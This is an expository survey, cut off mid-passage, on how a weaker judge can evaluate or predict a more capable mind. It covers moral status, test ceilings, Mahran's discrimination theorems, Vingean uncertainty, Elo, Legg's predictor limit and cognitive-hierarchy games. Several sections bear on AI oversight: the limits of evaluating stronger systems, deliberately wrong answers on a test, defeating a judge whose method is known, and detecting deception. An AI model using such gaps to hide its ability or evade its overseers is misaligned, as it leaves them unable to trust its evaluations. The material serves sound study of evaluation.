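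Mill ranks pleasures by the preferences of people who can enjoy both the higher and the lower kinds, so he excludes anyone who has lost the capacity for higher pleasures. He doesn't consider that education might destroy the capacity for simple ones. A trained violinist, for example, may be unable to enjoy a cheerful village band that plays out of tune. By the same rule, she shouldn't be allowed to judge the pleasure of listening to the band. If Mill excludes only people who end up preferring the lower pleasure, his test will almost always favor the higher one.

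It is also unclear what people are judging when they refuse to change places. Mill says that few would consent to become an animal, even if promised the fullest allowance of an animal's pleasures, but none of them has tried it. He considers whether they refuse out of pride or love of liberty, and decides that the best name for their motive is a sense of dignity, which is an essential part of happiness for those in whom it is strong. That is a good reason to think that Socrates would be worse off as a pig, but no reason to think that the pig is badly off, since the pig doesn't feel the lack of dignity.

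Mill's test works best when one person can have both experiences and still enjoy each, like someone who plays both draughts and chess. A judge who applies it to other kinds of creature in effect ranks them by how many of his own pleasures they share, so he always ranks highest. A more capable being could reason about people in the same way. We could not contradict it about its pleasures, because we would know only our own. But it would know no more about our pleasures than Socrates knows about the pig's, unless it had once been human.

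### A moral status above personhood

Some philosophers have asked whether people could use biotechnology or computer implants to become beings that matter more morally than people do now. Allen Buchanan set the terms of this debate in 2009. For Buchanan, a being has moral standing if it counts morally in its own right. Moral status is comparative, so one being with moral standing can have a higher status than another. Most people would save a stranger from a fire before saving a cat, and many would explain this by saying that persons have a higher status than cats. On the account Buchanan favours, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, a person is a being that can reason about what to do, hold others accountable and be accountable to them.

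Buchanan doubts that there is any moral status above personhood, because he regards personhood as a threshold. Any being with the capacity to reason meets it, and reasoning better does not raise a being's status. Neiders (2015), in *Can There Be Post-Persons*, compares this to a driving licence, which gives good and bad drivers the same rights. If Buchanan is right, radical enhancement would produce a better reasoner with the same status as everyone else. The main rival view is that a being's status rises with the number of its interests. According to Neiders, Buchanan prefers the threshold view largely because it explains why all persons deserve equal respect even though some reason much better than others.

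Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies that a different sort of threshold would explain this equality just as well. He imagines a school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Two intermediate students may differ a lot, but either would move up after a large enough improvement. Personhood could be like the intermediate class. All human persons would have the same status because they all fall within its range. A being far enough beyond that range, which Agar calls a post-person, could have a higher status. Neiders objects that Agar can't settle the matter by stipulating a new kind of threshold. Whether more than one threshold exists depends on what the capacity for practical reasoning is like, which remains an open question.

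Agar also has to explain what a higher moral status would be, since Buchanan holds that persons are already inviolable. Agar borrows an answer from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who thinks that inviolability comes in degrees. For instance, it would be acceptable to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant if that were the only way to stop the reactor from destroying a town. If saving some number of innocent lives would justify sacrificing one person, a post-person could be someone it would be wrong to sacrifice even to save that many.

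Buchanan's other challenge, which is harder to meet, is to say what a higher threshold would be. He finds the idea unconvincing unless someone can do this. We can easily imagine a being who could read the whole *Oxford English Dictionary* in minutes, but it is hard to see why this would make her matter more. Agar thinks we should expect this difficulty. He argues that if a status rests on a cognitive capacity, anyone who really understood the capacity could exercise it, if only haltingly, and so would already have the status. He compares this to understanding Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of proof in arithmetic. In his view, anyone who really understands the theorem can carry out the key steps of its proof.

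People often understand what a capacity is, and why it matters, without having it. They can see, for example, what sonar does for a bat and why a bat that lost it might starve. *The perils of post persons*, a largely sympathetic reply to Agar, argues that post-persons are easier to conceive of than he suggests. *Will cognitive enhancement create post-persons?* (Mihailov and Dragomir, 2018) describes two of the capacities that philosophers have proposed for such beings. McMahan suggests that enhanced beings might experience other people's mental states in some new way that would serve morality better than empathy does. Thomas Douglas suggests that they might be able to take part in some new form of social cooperation. Both proposals are vague, but unlike the example of speed-reading a dictionary, they at least indicate why the new capacity might matter morally.

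### Agar's induction

Agar begins his case for a moral status that nobody can describe by appealing to deference. It still seems absurd to him that 0.999… (with the nines repeating forever) equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians do. He thinks people should likewise defer about moral status to sincere beings who reason better than they do.

The mathematical example is kinder to him than the moral one. A doubter can check it with school algebra. Let x be 0.999…, so that 10x is 9.999…. Subtracting x from 10x leaves 9x = 9, so x = 1. People would have no such check on a verdict about moral status if they could not understand the basis for it. There is also no post-person to ask. Agar has to predict what such beings would say, and his only evidence for the prediction is an inductive argument:

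1. There are three known moral statuses: the zero status of rocks, the status of sentient non-persons such as sheep and toads, and the status of persons.
2. Practical reasoning can improve without limit. In this it is like mathematics, and unlike knowledge of English, which a speaker could in principle complete.
3. Since there are three statuses within the range of minds that people have met, there is probably at least one more in the vast range above them.

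Agar compares this to the search for intelligent life on other planets, which starts from one known case. He thinks his own argument is stronger because it starts from three.

Mihailov and Dragomir argue that Agar has only two known kinds of moral status to reason from, because a rock has none. They also reject his comparison with intelligent life on other planets. Astronomers reason from one instance of intelligent life to others, and can use physics and biology to judge how often the conditions for it occur. Agar reasons from known kinds of status to a new kind, without a theory of what produces them.

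Agar's inference would be more plausible if the known statuses were steps on a single scale. But animals have their status because they can feel, and persons have theirs because they can reason, which is a different sort of ability. Someone who has watched an egg become a caterpillar, then a chrysalis, then a butterfly can't tell from the number of stages whether another will follow. Mihailov and Dragomir add that moral progress has mostly brought more beings into the circle of concern, so better reasoners might conclude that all sentient beings have the same status. Post-persons remain possible, but Agar hasn't shown that they are likely.

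Agar nevertheless thinks them likely enough to be worth avoiding. People perform painful experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and if the research yields an expensive therapy for Parkinson's disease, human patients get it first. Post-persons might be just as entitled to sacrifice people for large benefits to themselves. People could not then complain of unfair treatment, although they could complain about the creation of post-persons. Agar concludes that it would be wrong to take the risk.

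*Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) grants that post-persons are possible but objects that Agar's argument favours mere persons. The objection has some force, since anyone who believes that post-persons would matter more than persons should presumably give great weight to the good lives post-persons would have. Agar can answer that nobody has a duty to create them, and that beings who never exist have no needs to neglect.

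### Where to draw the line

Hauskeller (2013), in *The moral status of post-persons*, rejects both of Agar's conclusions. He sees insufficient reason to expect radically enhanced humans to have a higher moral status, and he denies that it would be wrong to create them even if they did. In his view, people talk about moral status mostly as shorthand for differences in capacity that they consider morally relevant. Rocks, for example, have no moral status because they can't feel or think, so nothing anyone does can hurt them.

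If Hauskeller is right, it makes little sense to count statuses and extrapolate to the next one. We would have to find a particular difference and explain why it matters, which we can't do for a status that nobody can describe. His view is also awkward for Buchanan, because if status is only shorthand, persons are equal only as long as people consider no difference between them important enough to need a new word.

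The weakness of this shorthand is that it depends on who uses it. A difference can't strike a judge as relevant unless he notices it, and people can easily miss abilities they lack themselves, as the Blub programmer did. Hauskeller may well be right about how people assign moral status, but a being could have a claim on them because of something they overlooked.

Agar allows that there may be a moral status higher than any people know of. But the ranking he extends, from rocks through sheep to persons, is one that people made by comparing other things with themselves. He assumes that more capable minds would extend it in the same direction.

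Someone who accepts Buchanan's threshold can't rank one person above another for being cleverer or more like himself, and a post-person who accepted it couldn't rank people below his own kind. But the threshold doesn't protect beings that fall below it from being ranked lower, and persons decided where to put it. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* considers the objection that any such line is arbitrary, and argues that the objection gives compelling reasons to reject the moral superiority of persons over other animals.

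Philosophers also disagree about what moral status radically enhanced people would have. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* argues that anyone who bases moral status on respect for persons, as Buchanan does, must accept a higher threshold of moral status for such people. Gray, in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, argues that they would have lower moral status than the rest of us.

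## Formal results on what a test can show about a more capable mind

If Graham's Blub programmer had set an exam for the people who preferred Lisp, he would have learned little from it, because he would have had to mark it himself and could only have given marks for what he could recognize. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) states this problem mathematically. The paper is about evaluating AI systems, but its main theorems hold for any judge and examinee that fit its assumptions, including people.

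### What a mind can tell apart

Mahran assumes that a mind's reply to something depends only on how that thing appears to it, so it must reply in the same way to two things that look the same to it. We can therefore describe a mind by grouping the things it can't tell apart, and Mahran calls this grouping the mind's discrimination partition. A red apple and a green apple may be in the same group for a colour-blind judge, while for most people they are in separate groups.

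Let A(s) be what a judge A perceives when shown item s. Items s and t are in the same group for her if A(s) = A(t).

One mind's partition refines another's if it keeps apart everything the other keeps apart, and perhaps more. So an examinee B refines the judge A if, for every pair of items:

if B(s) = B(t), then A(s) = A(t)

Mahran then calls B "at least as sharp" as A. Two minds that group everything in the same way are equally sharp.

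A test is a set of items with a set G(s) of acceptable replies to each item s. The judge can grade a test correctly if the acceptable replies depend only on what she perceives, so that G(s) = G(t) whenever A(s) = A(t). A colour-blind judge can't correctly grade a test that asks people to name the colours of the two apples, because the right answers differ but the apples look the same to her.

### Two theorems

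Mahran proves that an examinee who refines the judge can pass every test she can grade, as long as each item has at least one acceptable reply. The proof has three steps:

1. Any two items that look the same to B also look the same to A. So B can work out what A perceives from what he perceives himself. There is a rule h such that A(s) = h(B(s)) for every item.
2. Whether a reply is acceptable depends only on what A perceives. So for each thing x that A might perceive, there is a reply r(x) that she will accept.
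3. When B meets an item s, he replies r(h(B(s))). This is the same as r(A(s)), which is acceptable.

The other theorem covers an examinee who misses a distinction. Suppose s and t look the same to him, so that B(s) = B(t), and no reply is acceptable for both. If the judge asks about both, the examinee must fail at least one, because he gives the same reply to each.

Mahran also describes the echo test, in which a judge presents an item and accepts any reply that she can't tell apart from it. If each of her groups contains at least one possible reply, an examinee can pass on every item exactly when he can tell apart every pair of items that she can. No other test that she can grade will reveal more about what he can tell apart.

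### Eight numbers

As a small example of the theorems, suppose the items are the numbers from 0 to 7, and three people each see only one property of a number.

| | Sees | Can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | whether it is odd or even | 0, 2, 4, 6; and 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| Ben | its remainder on division by 4 | 0, 4; and 1, 5; and 2, 6; and 3, 7 |
| Cleo | whether it is below 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3; and 4, 5, 6, 7 |

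In the echo test, Ann shows Ben a number and accepts any number in reply that looks the same to her. Ben passes by replying 0 when he sees a remainder of 0 or 2, and 1 when he sees a remainder of 1 or 3. His reply always matches Ann's number in being even or odd.

Cleo can't pass. She can't tell 0 from 1, so she gives both the same reply, either "odd" or "even". Each of her groups has two odd and two even numbers, so she gets exactly four of the eight right whichever replies she gives.

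If Ben gives Ann the echo test, she fails because she can't tell 0 from 2. Ben can, so he will reject her reply to one of them. Ben passes Ann's test but she fails his, so he is above her.

If Cleo gives Ann the test, Ann fails again, since 0 and 4 are both even and only one is below 4. Ann and Cleo each fail the other's test because each sees something the other misses, so neither is above the other. Refinement is therefore only a partial order, which is all Graham needed for his ranking of programming languages. Mahran expects most pairs of differently built minds to be like Ann and Cleo.

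Ann is likely to misjudge Cleo. Someone who couldn't tell any of the numbers apart, and always replied 0, would also get four out of eight. If Ann goes by the score, she will conclude that Cleo sees nothing, even though Cleo sees something Ann can't. People may well underestimate animals whose senses differ from ours in the same way, if they test them only on distinctions that matter to people.

### A floor without a ceiling

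When Ben passes, Ann learns that he can tell odd numbers from even ones. This gives her a lower bound on his ability but no upper bound, because someone who can tell only odd from even could give the same replies as someone who can tell every number apart.

We can measure how much Ann learns from a pass by counting the examinees it leaves possible. There are 4,140 ways to sort eight numbers into groups, and each describes a possible examinee. Only examinees who never group an odd number with an even one can pass Ann's test. They can divide the four even numbers in 15 ways and the four odd ones in 15 ways, which leaves 15 × 15 = 225 possibilities. One of these is Ann's own grouping, and the other 224 are sharper. If Ben were the judge, a pass would leave only 16. Ann can't get down to 16 by asking more questions or being stricter, because that would take a test only a sharper judge could grade.

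A failure can also mislead, because it shows that the examinee can't tell two things apart only if he tried to pass and knew what the judge would accept. Suppose an examinee can tell all eight numbers apart but thinks that Ben, the judge, cares only whether a number is odd or even. Shown a 6, he might reply 0, and Ben would fail him.

Even an honest failure shows only where the examinee fell short. Mahran gives the example of a judge who marks worked solutions by the final answer alone. One examinee follows the reasoning perfectly but misreads every 8 as a 3, so he fails, and the judge learns nothing about how well he reasons. Another reads both the reasoning and the answers correctly, but the judge can't distinguish him from someone who reads only the answers.

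### School tests that are too easy

Schools have a similar problem with pupils who get everything right. Educators say that such a pupil has hit the test's ceiling, meaning its top score. The term is confusing here because "ceiling" can also mean an upper limit on the pupil's ability, which a perfect score does not establish.

Ho and Yu, in *Descriptive Statistics for Modern Test Score Distributions*, examined 504 sets of results from state tests that American pupils took in 2010 and 2011. On some tests in New York and Texas, more than 10 per cent of pupils got the top score. Programmes for gifted children often admit pupils above the 90th, 95th or 96th percentile, and on these tests all three percentiles fell at the top score.

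A perfect score is awkward for statisticians because it has no best estimate. In the Rasch model, a standard way of turning answers into a measure of ability, the chance that a pupil of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b is:

1/(1 + e^(b − θ))

A pupil's chance of answering correctly rises with ability on every question, so however able we suppose a pupil with a perfect score to be, a slightly abler one would have been slightly more likely to get that score. The usual way to estimate ability is to choose the level that makes the result most probable, but for a perfect score no such level exists.

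On a test of 20 equally hard questions, a pupil with a 50 per cent chance of answering each one correctly would get a perfect score about once in a million attempts. A pupil with a 99 per cent chance on each would get one 82 per cent of the time, and a pupil with a 99.9 per cent chance would get one 98 per cent of the time. So a perfect score all but rules out the first pupil, but it is very weak evidence about which of the other two took the test.

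Test-makers have to report some number for a perfect score, so they choose one by judgement or by extrapolating. Ho and Yu found that in eight states the gap between a perfect score and one wrong answer could be more than a standard deviation. A technical note, *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores*, describes several ways of choosing the number. All of them assume that pupils are given tests that suit them, so a pupil with a perfect score is probably only slightly beyond the test's range. That is sensible for a class of ten-year-olds, whose teacher already knows roughly what they can do. But the upper limit on a pupil's ability then comes from what the teacher already believed, so a judge who knows nothing about a mind except its perfect score cannot justify setting one.

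A test can also be easier than its labels suggest. *Value-Added to What?* (Koedel and Betts, 2009) reports that in 2006–07, 90 per cent of Mississippi's fourth-graders were at least "proficient" in reading on the state's test, while 19 per cent were on the national one. To find out whether easy tests distort estimates of how much teachers improve their pupils' scores, Koedel and Betts took San Diego results that showed no sign of a ceiling and artificially capped the top scores. The estimates hardly changed until the test became about as easy as a minimum-competency test. A ceiling is therefore a much smaller problem for comparing the teachers of whole classes than for measuring the best pupil in a class.

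### Testing above a pupil's grade

Schools remedy this by giving able children tests meant for older ones. Hansen (1992), in *Discovering highly gifted students*, traces the practice to the psychologist Leta Hollingworth, who in 1916 tested a boy she called Child E. At eight years and four months old, he easily passed everything intended for twelve-year-olds and earned more credit on the questions for fourteen-year-olds and adults. Hollingworth calculated his IQ as 187 but concluded that this was too low, because the test didn't have enough hard questions. She then gave him tests for college students.

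In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley began doing this on a national scale. His talent search took pupils of about twelve or thirteen who had done extremely well on tests for their own grade, and gave them the SAT, an exam for college applicants. Hansen reproduces results for pupils who had all scored at the 99th percentile in their own grade:

| SAT score | Mathematics | Verbal |
|---|---|---|
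| 200–300 | 2% | 6% |
| 310–400 | 21% | 39% |
| 410–500 | 40% | 40% |
| 510–600 | 29% | 13% |
| 610–700 | 6% | 2% |
| 710–800 | 1% | 1% |

The grade-level test had put all these children in one group, and the SAT spread them over its whole range.

The differences seem to matter later in life. Researchers followed 259 people who had scored in the top 0.01 per cent for their age on above-level tests, and 37 per cent earned doctorates, according to the Vanderbilt Kennedy Center. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, review a study that has followed more than 5,000 talented people since the 1970s, along with other research, and find little evidence for the popular idea that extra ability stops helping beyond some point. Some of this may be due to the testing itself, though. Hansen describes an Australian boy, Adrian Seng,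 who scored 760 on the mathematics SAT at the age of eight. His school let him skip grades and designed a programme for him because of the score, so the test affected his education as well as measuring his ability.

An above-level test can still be too easy. In *Cognitive Ability and Non-Ability Trait Predictors of Academic Achievement*, ninth-graders took a version of an ability test that its developers recommended for high-ability pupils of that age, and some got perfect scores on every part. Hansen advises retesting with harder material until the child gets enough questions wrong to score within two standard deviations of the test's average.

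Above-level testing works because adults can write and mark questions that are too hard for children. A judge assessing a mind more capable than anyone available has nobody to ask for a harder test. She may still be able to set a problem she couldn't solve herself, if checking the answer is easier than finding it.

### Blind spots

Mahran proves that a judge can't discover which distinctions she is missing by considering how each item looks to her on its own. Anything she says about an item depends on how it appears to her, so if 0 and 2 look the same to Ann, she will say the same about both. She can list the questions she got wrong if someone has told her, but not the differences she has never noticed. Hofweber's thinking integers, who had no idea that fractions existed, were in the same position.

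The proof applies only to items that she meets separately. For example, two shades of paint may look identical on different days but plainly different side by side. Mahran counts the pair as a new item, and the theorem does not limit how the pair looks.

Other people can also reveal a blind spot. A colour-blind woman can hold the two apples behind her back, bring one out at a time, and ask a friend which it is. If he is right twenty times in a row, she knows that he sees a difference she doesn't, because guessing would do that only about once in a million tries. She still can't check which of the apples is red. Mahran makes the general point that a sharper mind can show a judge that it sees a difference, but a judge who can't see the difference can't tell whether what that mind says about it is right.

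Mahran concludes from this that to certify that a judge is sharp enough, we would need a sharper judge, and someone would then have to certify her. He grants that the chain may be finite, but then nobody in it has certified the last judge.

Mahran may be too quick to set aside the help a judge can get from the world. By his own definitions, a judge's tools can count as part of the judge, so a colour-blind woman with a colour meter can tell the apples apart. Results can help in the same way, as they did for Viaweb's customers, but only when they arrive soon enough and are plain enough for the judge to recognise.

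### What the theorems leave out

The theorems are about telling things apart, which is necessary for competence but not sufficient. If two questions have different answers, someone who can't tell them apart will get one wrong. But anyone who can read can tell the questions in a mathematics exam apart, and most readers would still fail it, and a machine that only copies its input passes the echo test perfectly. Mahran proves that a sharp examinee "can pass" in the sense that some rule for replying would pass, but the examinee may be unable to work out that rule.

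This makes the theorems more useful for understanding judges than examinees. A judge who can't tell a good answer from a better one can't reward the better one, whoever wrote it. The same is true of the AI judges whose errors researchers have begun to measure. The lack of a ceiling doesn't depend on the gap between discrimination and competence, since the Rasch model, which is about getting answers right, leads to the same result.

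Mahran also assumes that the judge asks about every item. This is easy with eight numbers, but real tests include only a sample of the possible questions. Suppose there are 1,000 possible questions, the examinee confuses two of them with each other, and the judge picks 100 at random. She will pick both of the confused questions only about 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise she may miss the confusion. Mahran doesn't work out how many questions a judge would need in practice.

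Guessing also weakens the floor. Cleo could toss a coin and reply 0 or 1. If she gives an even number with probability p, her chance of being right about both 0 and 1 is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. If Ann asks about each number five times, Cleo's chance of getting all ten right is at most 1/4^5, or about one in a thousand.

Finally, the examinee must not carry anything over from one question to the next. If Ann goes through the numbers in order, Cleo can pass by replying 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, without working out whether any number is odd or even. Ann can prevent this by shuffling the numbers, as long as Cleo doesn't learn the new order.

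## Formal models of predicting a more capable mind

A judge who can't grade a more capable mind's answers can still try to predict what that mind will do. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge found this hard. He never wrote the story he planned about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

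Yudkowsky argued that a person can't predict everything a more capable mind will do. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the argument with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as it did by making those moves himself. A weaker player therefore can't predict them all, though he can be nearly certain that Deep Blue will beat him.

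### What the argument rules out

The argument is sound, but it rules out only perfect prediction. Many chess moves are easy to foresee, because they recapture a piece or are the only way out of check. Suppose a club player has a 90 per cent chance of predicting each of a master's moves. If his misses are independent, his chance of predicting all 40 of her moves in a game is 0.9^40, or about 1.5 per cent. He will usually miss about four, and she may win because of those moves.

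The argument also applies only where knowing which move to make is enough to be able to make it. A spectator may know that a tennis champion is about to serve wide and still be unable to serve like her. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the condition that the person predicting has no machine to help, since anyone with a copy of Deep Blue could predict its moves by running it.

Failing to predict a mind doesn't show that it is more capable. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a program might surprise people by looking for solutions where they find it hard to look, yet be worse at the task overall. A beginner's blunders can surprise a master too. In very simple games, such as noughts and crosses, even a more capable mind can't outplay most adults with moves they don't understand, because they already know how to avoid losing.

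The argument holds however the judge arrives at his predictions, but his method greatly affects what he understands. A club chess player who has seen a master play the same opening a hundred times can predict her next ten moves, and copy them, without knowing why they are good. He will play as well as she does until he reaches a position he hasn't seen.

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys methods computer programs use to predict one another, including observation and reasoning. In fictitious play, a player counts an opponent's past moves. If the opponent has chosen "rock" in six rounds out of ten, the player expects "rock" with a probability of 0.6. In recursive reasoning, the player instead works out what the opponent believes, including what the opponent believes about the player.

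Counting doesn't require understanding the other mind's reasons, so it can work on a more capable mind as well as on a less capable one. Programs that predict human chess moves learn from records of past games in much the same way. But the method assumes that the other mind will keep behaving as it has, and that the judge can tell when a situation matches an earlier one. Albrecht and Stone warn that predictions can be very unreliable if the judge doesn't know what the other's decisions depend on. This is a particular danger when the other mind is more capable, because it may respond to differences that the judge can't perceive.

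### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asks what it means for him to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than an ordinary grandmaster. He isn't good enough at chess to tell them apart by their moves. If he had to guess either player's next move, he would pick the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is better amounts to a prediction about how their game will end.

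He compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in a strange city. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident they will arrive. For this he needs to believe that his friend knows the city, wants to get him there, and plans well enough to do it, but he doesn't need to know the city himself.

The passenger would lose his confidence if he didn't know where his friend wanted to go. The rules of chess define each player's goal, but people and other minds seldom state their aims. An observer can sometimes infer an aim from past results, and can also recognise ability without knowing the aim. Arbital gives the example of finding a huge alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry power efficiently, and that the builders were very capable, without knowing what the machine was for.

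A thought experiment in the same entry shows how much a prediction about the result adds to predictions about the moves. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a club player estimates the probability of each legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random according to those probabilities. The player's predictions about the next move are identical for both programs, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and may well expect to beat RandomBlue.

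Suppose the human player gives a 1 per cent chance to a move that seems to throw away the queen. If RandomBlue plays it, he takes the queen and expects to win sooner. If Deep Blue plays it, he concludes that he has missed something and that his position is worse than he thought. His beliefs are consistent because he can't work out where all the possible moves lead. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains that the rules of chess fix the consequences of every move, but nobody can see them all, so a strong player's surprising move gives information about them.

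The club player therefore judges the same move a blunder or a masterstroke depending on which program made it. This is reasonable if he knows each program's record, but without one he is like the guru's reader, who assumes that whatever he can't follow is deep.

A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* objected that there is nothing remarkable about predicting a result without the steps. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. This kind of predictability is a sign that something is steering towards a result, but the commenter is right that it isn't a sign of great intelligence. A system's capability depends on what obstacles it can overcome, and a thermostat can overcome only small ones, such as an open window.

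### Ratings

Chess players put a number on how much they can overcome. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating. If player A has rating A and player B has rating B, A's expected score against B is:

1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If A's rating is 400 points higher than the opponent's, A's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^−1) = 10/11, or about 0.91. A could average 0.91 by winning 91 games in every hundred and losing 9, or by winning 82 and drawing 18, so the expected score alone doesn't give A's chance of winning. At a gap of 200 points the expected score is 0.76, and at 800 points it is 0.99.

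The ratings depend only on results. After each game, a player's rating changes by a fixed number, say 20, times the difference between the actual and the expected score. If B is rated 400 points below A and wins, B gains 20 × (1 − 1/11), or about 18 points. If A wins, A gains only about 2. Someone who knows nothing about chess except how to tell who won could keep the ratings up to date. They could also use them to predict the result of a game between two grandmasters better than a club player who relied on studying the grandmasters' moves.

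The system assumes that all players can be placed on a single scale of ability. If A is rated 400 points above B, and B 400 above C, the formula gives A an expected score of 0.99 against C, even if they have never met. That would be wrong if C's style troubled A, just as paper beats rock even though rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper. The formula also has the same form as the Rasch model, with an opponent in place of an exam question, so it gives no best estimate for a player who has won every game. Estimating her rating requires an opponent who can sometimes draw with or beat her.

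### Legg's limit on predictors

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), the computer scientist Shane Legg gives a mathematical answer to a version of the question of how much a mind needs in order to predict others. He considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that can be generated by a computer program. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is also a program, which takes the sequence so far as input and guesses the next digit. It has learned the sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are correct.

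Legg proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. The proof builds a sequence to defeat any given predictor:

1. Ask the predictor what it expects the first digit to be, and write down the opposite.
2. Show it that digit, ask what it expects next, and again write down the opposite. Continue in this way for ever.
3. The predictor is wrong every time, so it never learns the sequence.
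4. A program for generating the sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few extra lines that reverse its guesses. So the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor.

Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than itself. If a predictor can learn every sequence up to complexity n, its own complexity can't be much below n. For example, a predictor that guesses 0 first and then predicts that each digit will repeat the last gets every digit of the simple sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ... wrong. Making the predictor guess at random some of the time doesn't solve the problem, because a sequence can always contain whichever digit the predictor is less likely to guess.

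Legg also shows that a predictor of complexity only slightly above n is enough. The theorem is about learning every sequence up to a certain complexity, so it doesn't show that a simple mind can't predict a complex one. A simple predictor can learn some sequences that are vastly more complex than itself. If a sequence consists of a million random bits followed by endless 0s, a predictor that always guesses 0 will be wrong about half a million times and then always right. A judge may also be able to predict a much more complex mind if that mind's behaviour settles into a simple pattern.

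Complexity is also different from capacity. A program that recites a telephone directory is long but can do little, while a program that plays perfect chess can be short because it only has to search every possible continuation to the end, though no computer could finish the search. Legg's main theorem does not account for this practical limit, because it gives predictors unlimited time and memory. He notes that the same reasoning works for measures of complexity that include running time, which makes the result more relevant to real judges.

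The sequences that require a complex predictor are also extremely slow to generate. Legg proves that one fixed, simple predictor can eventually learn any sequence whose first n digits take fewer than 2^n steps to compute, once n is large enough. Any mind that has to act in reasonable time would presumably fall within that limit. But the predictor tries all programs up to a length that grows with the sequence. After 100 digits, it would need to run more than 10^30 programs, for up to 10^30 steps or more each. Legg's results therefore leave open whether more capable minds are predictable in principle, but this predictor would need too much computation to predict them in practice.

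The proof shows that a judge can't predict a mind that knows how he makes his predictions and has a reason to prove him wrong. Such a mind doesn't have to be much more complex than the judge.

### Levels of reasoning

Economists use a guessing game to study how minds predict each other. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who assumes that the others choose at random expects an average of 50, so she guesses 33. A player who expects the others to guess 33 guesses 22, and one more step leads to 15. Anyone who continues indefinitely arrives at 0. The number of steps a player can take is one measure of her depth of mentalising, which is how many layers of "she thinks that I think" she can keep track of.

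In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), the economist Rosemarie Nagel had groups of 15 to 18 students play for a prize of 20 German marks, then about $13. In the first round of the game where the target was two thirds of the average, the average guess was 36.73, and nobody chose 0. Almost half of the guesses were close to 33 or 22, and no more than about a tenth of the students took three or more steps of reasoning.

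A player who takes two steps of reasoning can predict that a player who takes one will guess 33, because he can reproduce her reasoning before adding the step that brings him to 22. She can't predict his guess, because she assumes that everyone else chooses at random and is as likely to pick 22 as any other number. When she sees his 22, she takes it for luck and attributes less reasoning to him than he used, without noticing that there was anything to explain.

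A one-step player can't picture a two-step player, because anyone who can do that is no longer a one-step player. This resembles Vinge's argument, but here the limit is partly a matter of definition. A person can move up a step by thinking harder or reading an explanation of the steps.

The player who reasons furthest does not always win. The average guess was 36.73, so the winning guess, at two-thirds of the average, would have been close to 24.5. A student who had followed the logic all the way to 0 would have lost to one who stopped at 22. The best guess depends on how far the other players will reason, so someone predicting less capable reasoners needs to know their limits as well as the logic.

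Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, estimated how many steps people take. In their model, everyone thinks that he has reasoned further than all the others. Each player has a correct idea of the proportions of shallower players, but overlooks anyone who thinks as deeply as he does or more deeply. The share of people who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula fixed by its average t:

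e^(−t) × t^k / k!

An average of about 1.5 steps fits many games. The median of 60 estimates from games other than the guessing game was 1.55. With an average of 1.5, 22 per cent of players take no steps, 33 per cent take one, 25 per cent take two, and 19 per cent take more. A two-step player thinks that 40 per cent of the others choose at random and 60 per cent guess 33, so he expects an average of 40 and guesses 27. He leaves out the 44 per cent of players who think at least as far as he does.

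Camerer and colleagues also compared groups of people who had played the guessing game:

| Group | Average guess | Estimated average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| 80-year-olds | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| American high-school students | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| People with economics doctorates | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| Portfolio managers | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Students at Caltech, a science university | 23.0 | 3.0 |
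| Game theorists | 19.1 | 3.7 |

A player's guess depends both on what she can work out and on what she thinks the others will work out, so the guesses don't rank players by ability. A game theorist who expects to play against other game theorists has good reason to guess low, but the same guess would have lost among the chief executives, where the winning number was about 25. Players may also reason through fewer steps than they could. In a related game, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 roughly doubled the estimated number of steps, and asking players to write down what they expect from others sometimes raises it too.

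### Noticing that one's model has failed

A shallow reasoner who can't model a deeper one may still notice that something is wrong. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with simulated players in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in tenths. If the receiver accepts an offer of 0.3, it gets 0.3 and the sender keeps 0.7. If it refuses, both get nothing.

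The receiver in the simulation can model only simple senders. Some are greedy, opening with an offer close to zero and raising it each time the receiver refuses, up to a limit. Others choose their offers at random. The receiver's best policy against a greedy sender is to refuse until the offers stop rising. It should accept any offer from a random sender, because refusing achieves nothing.

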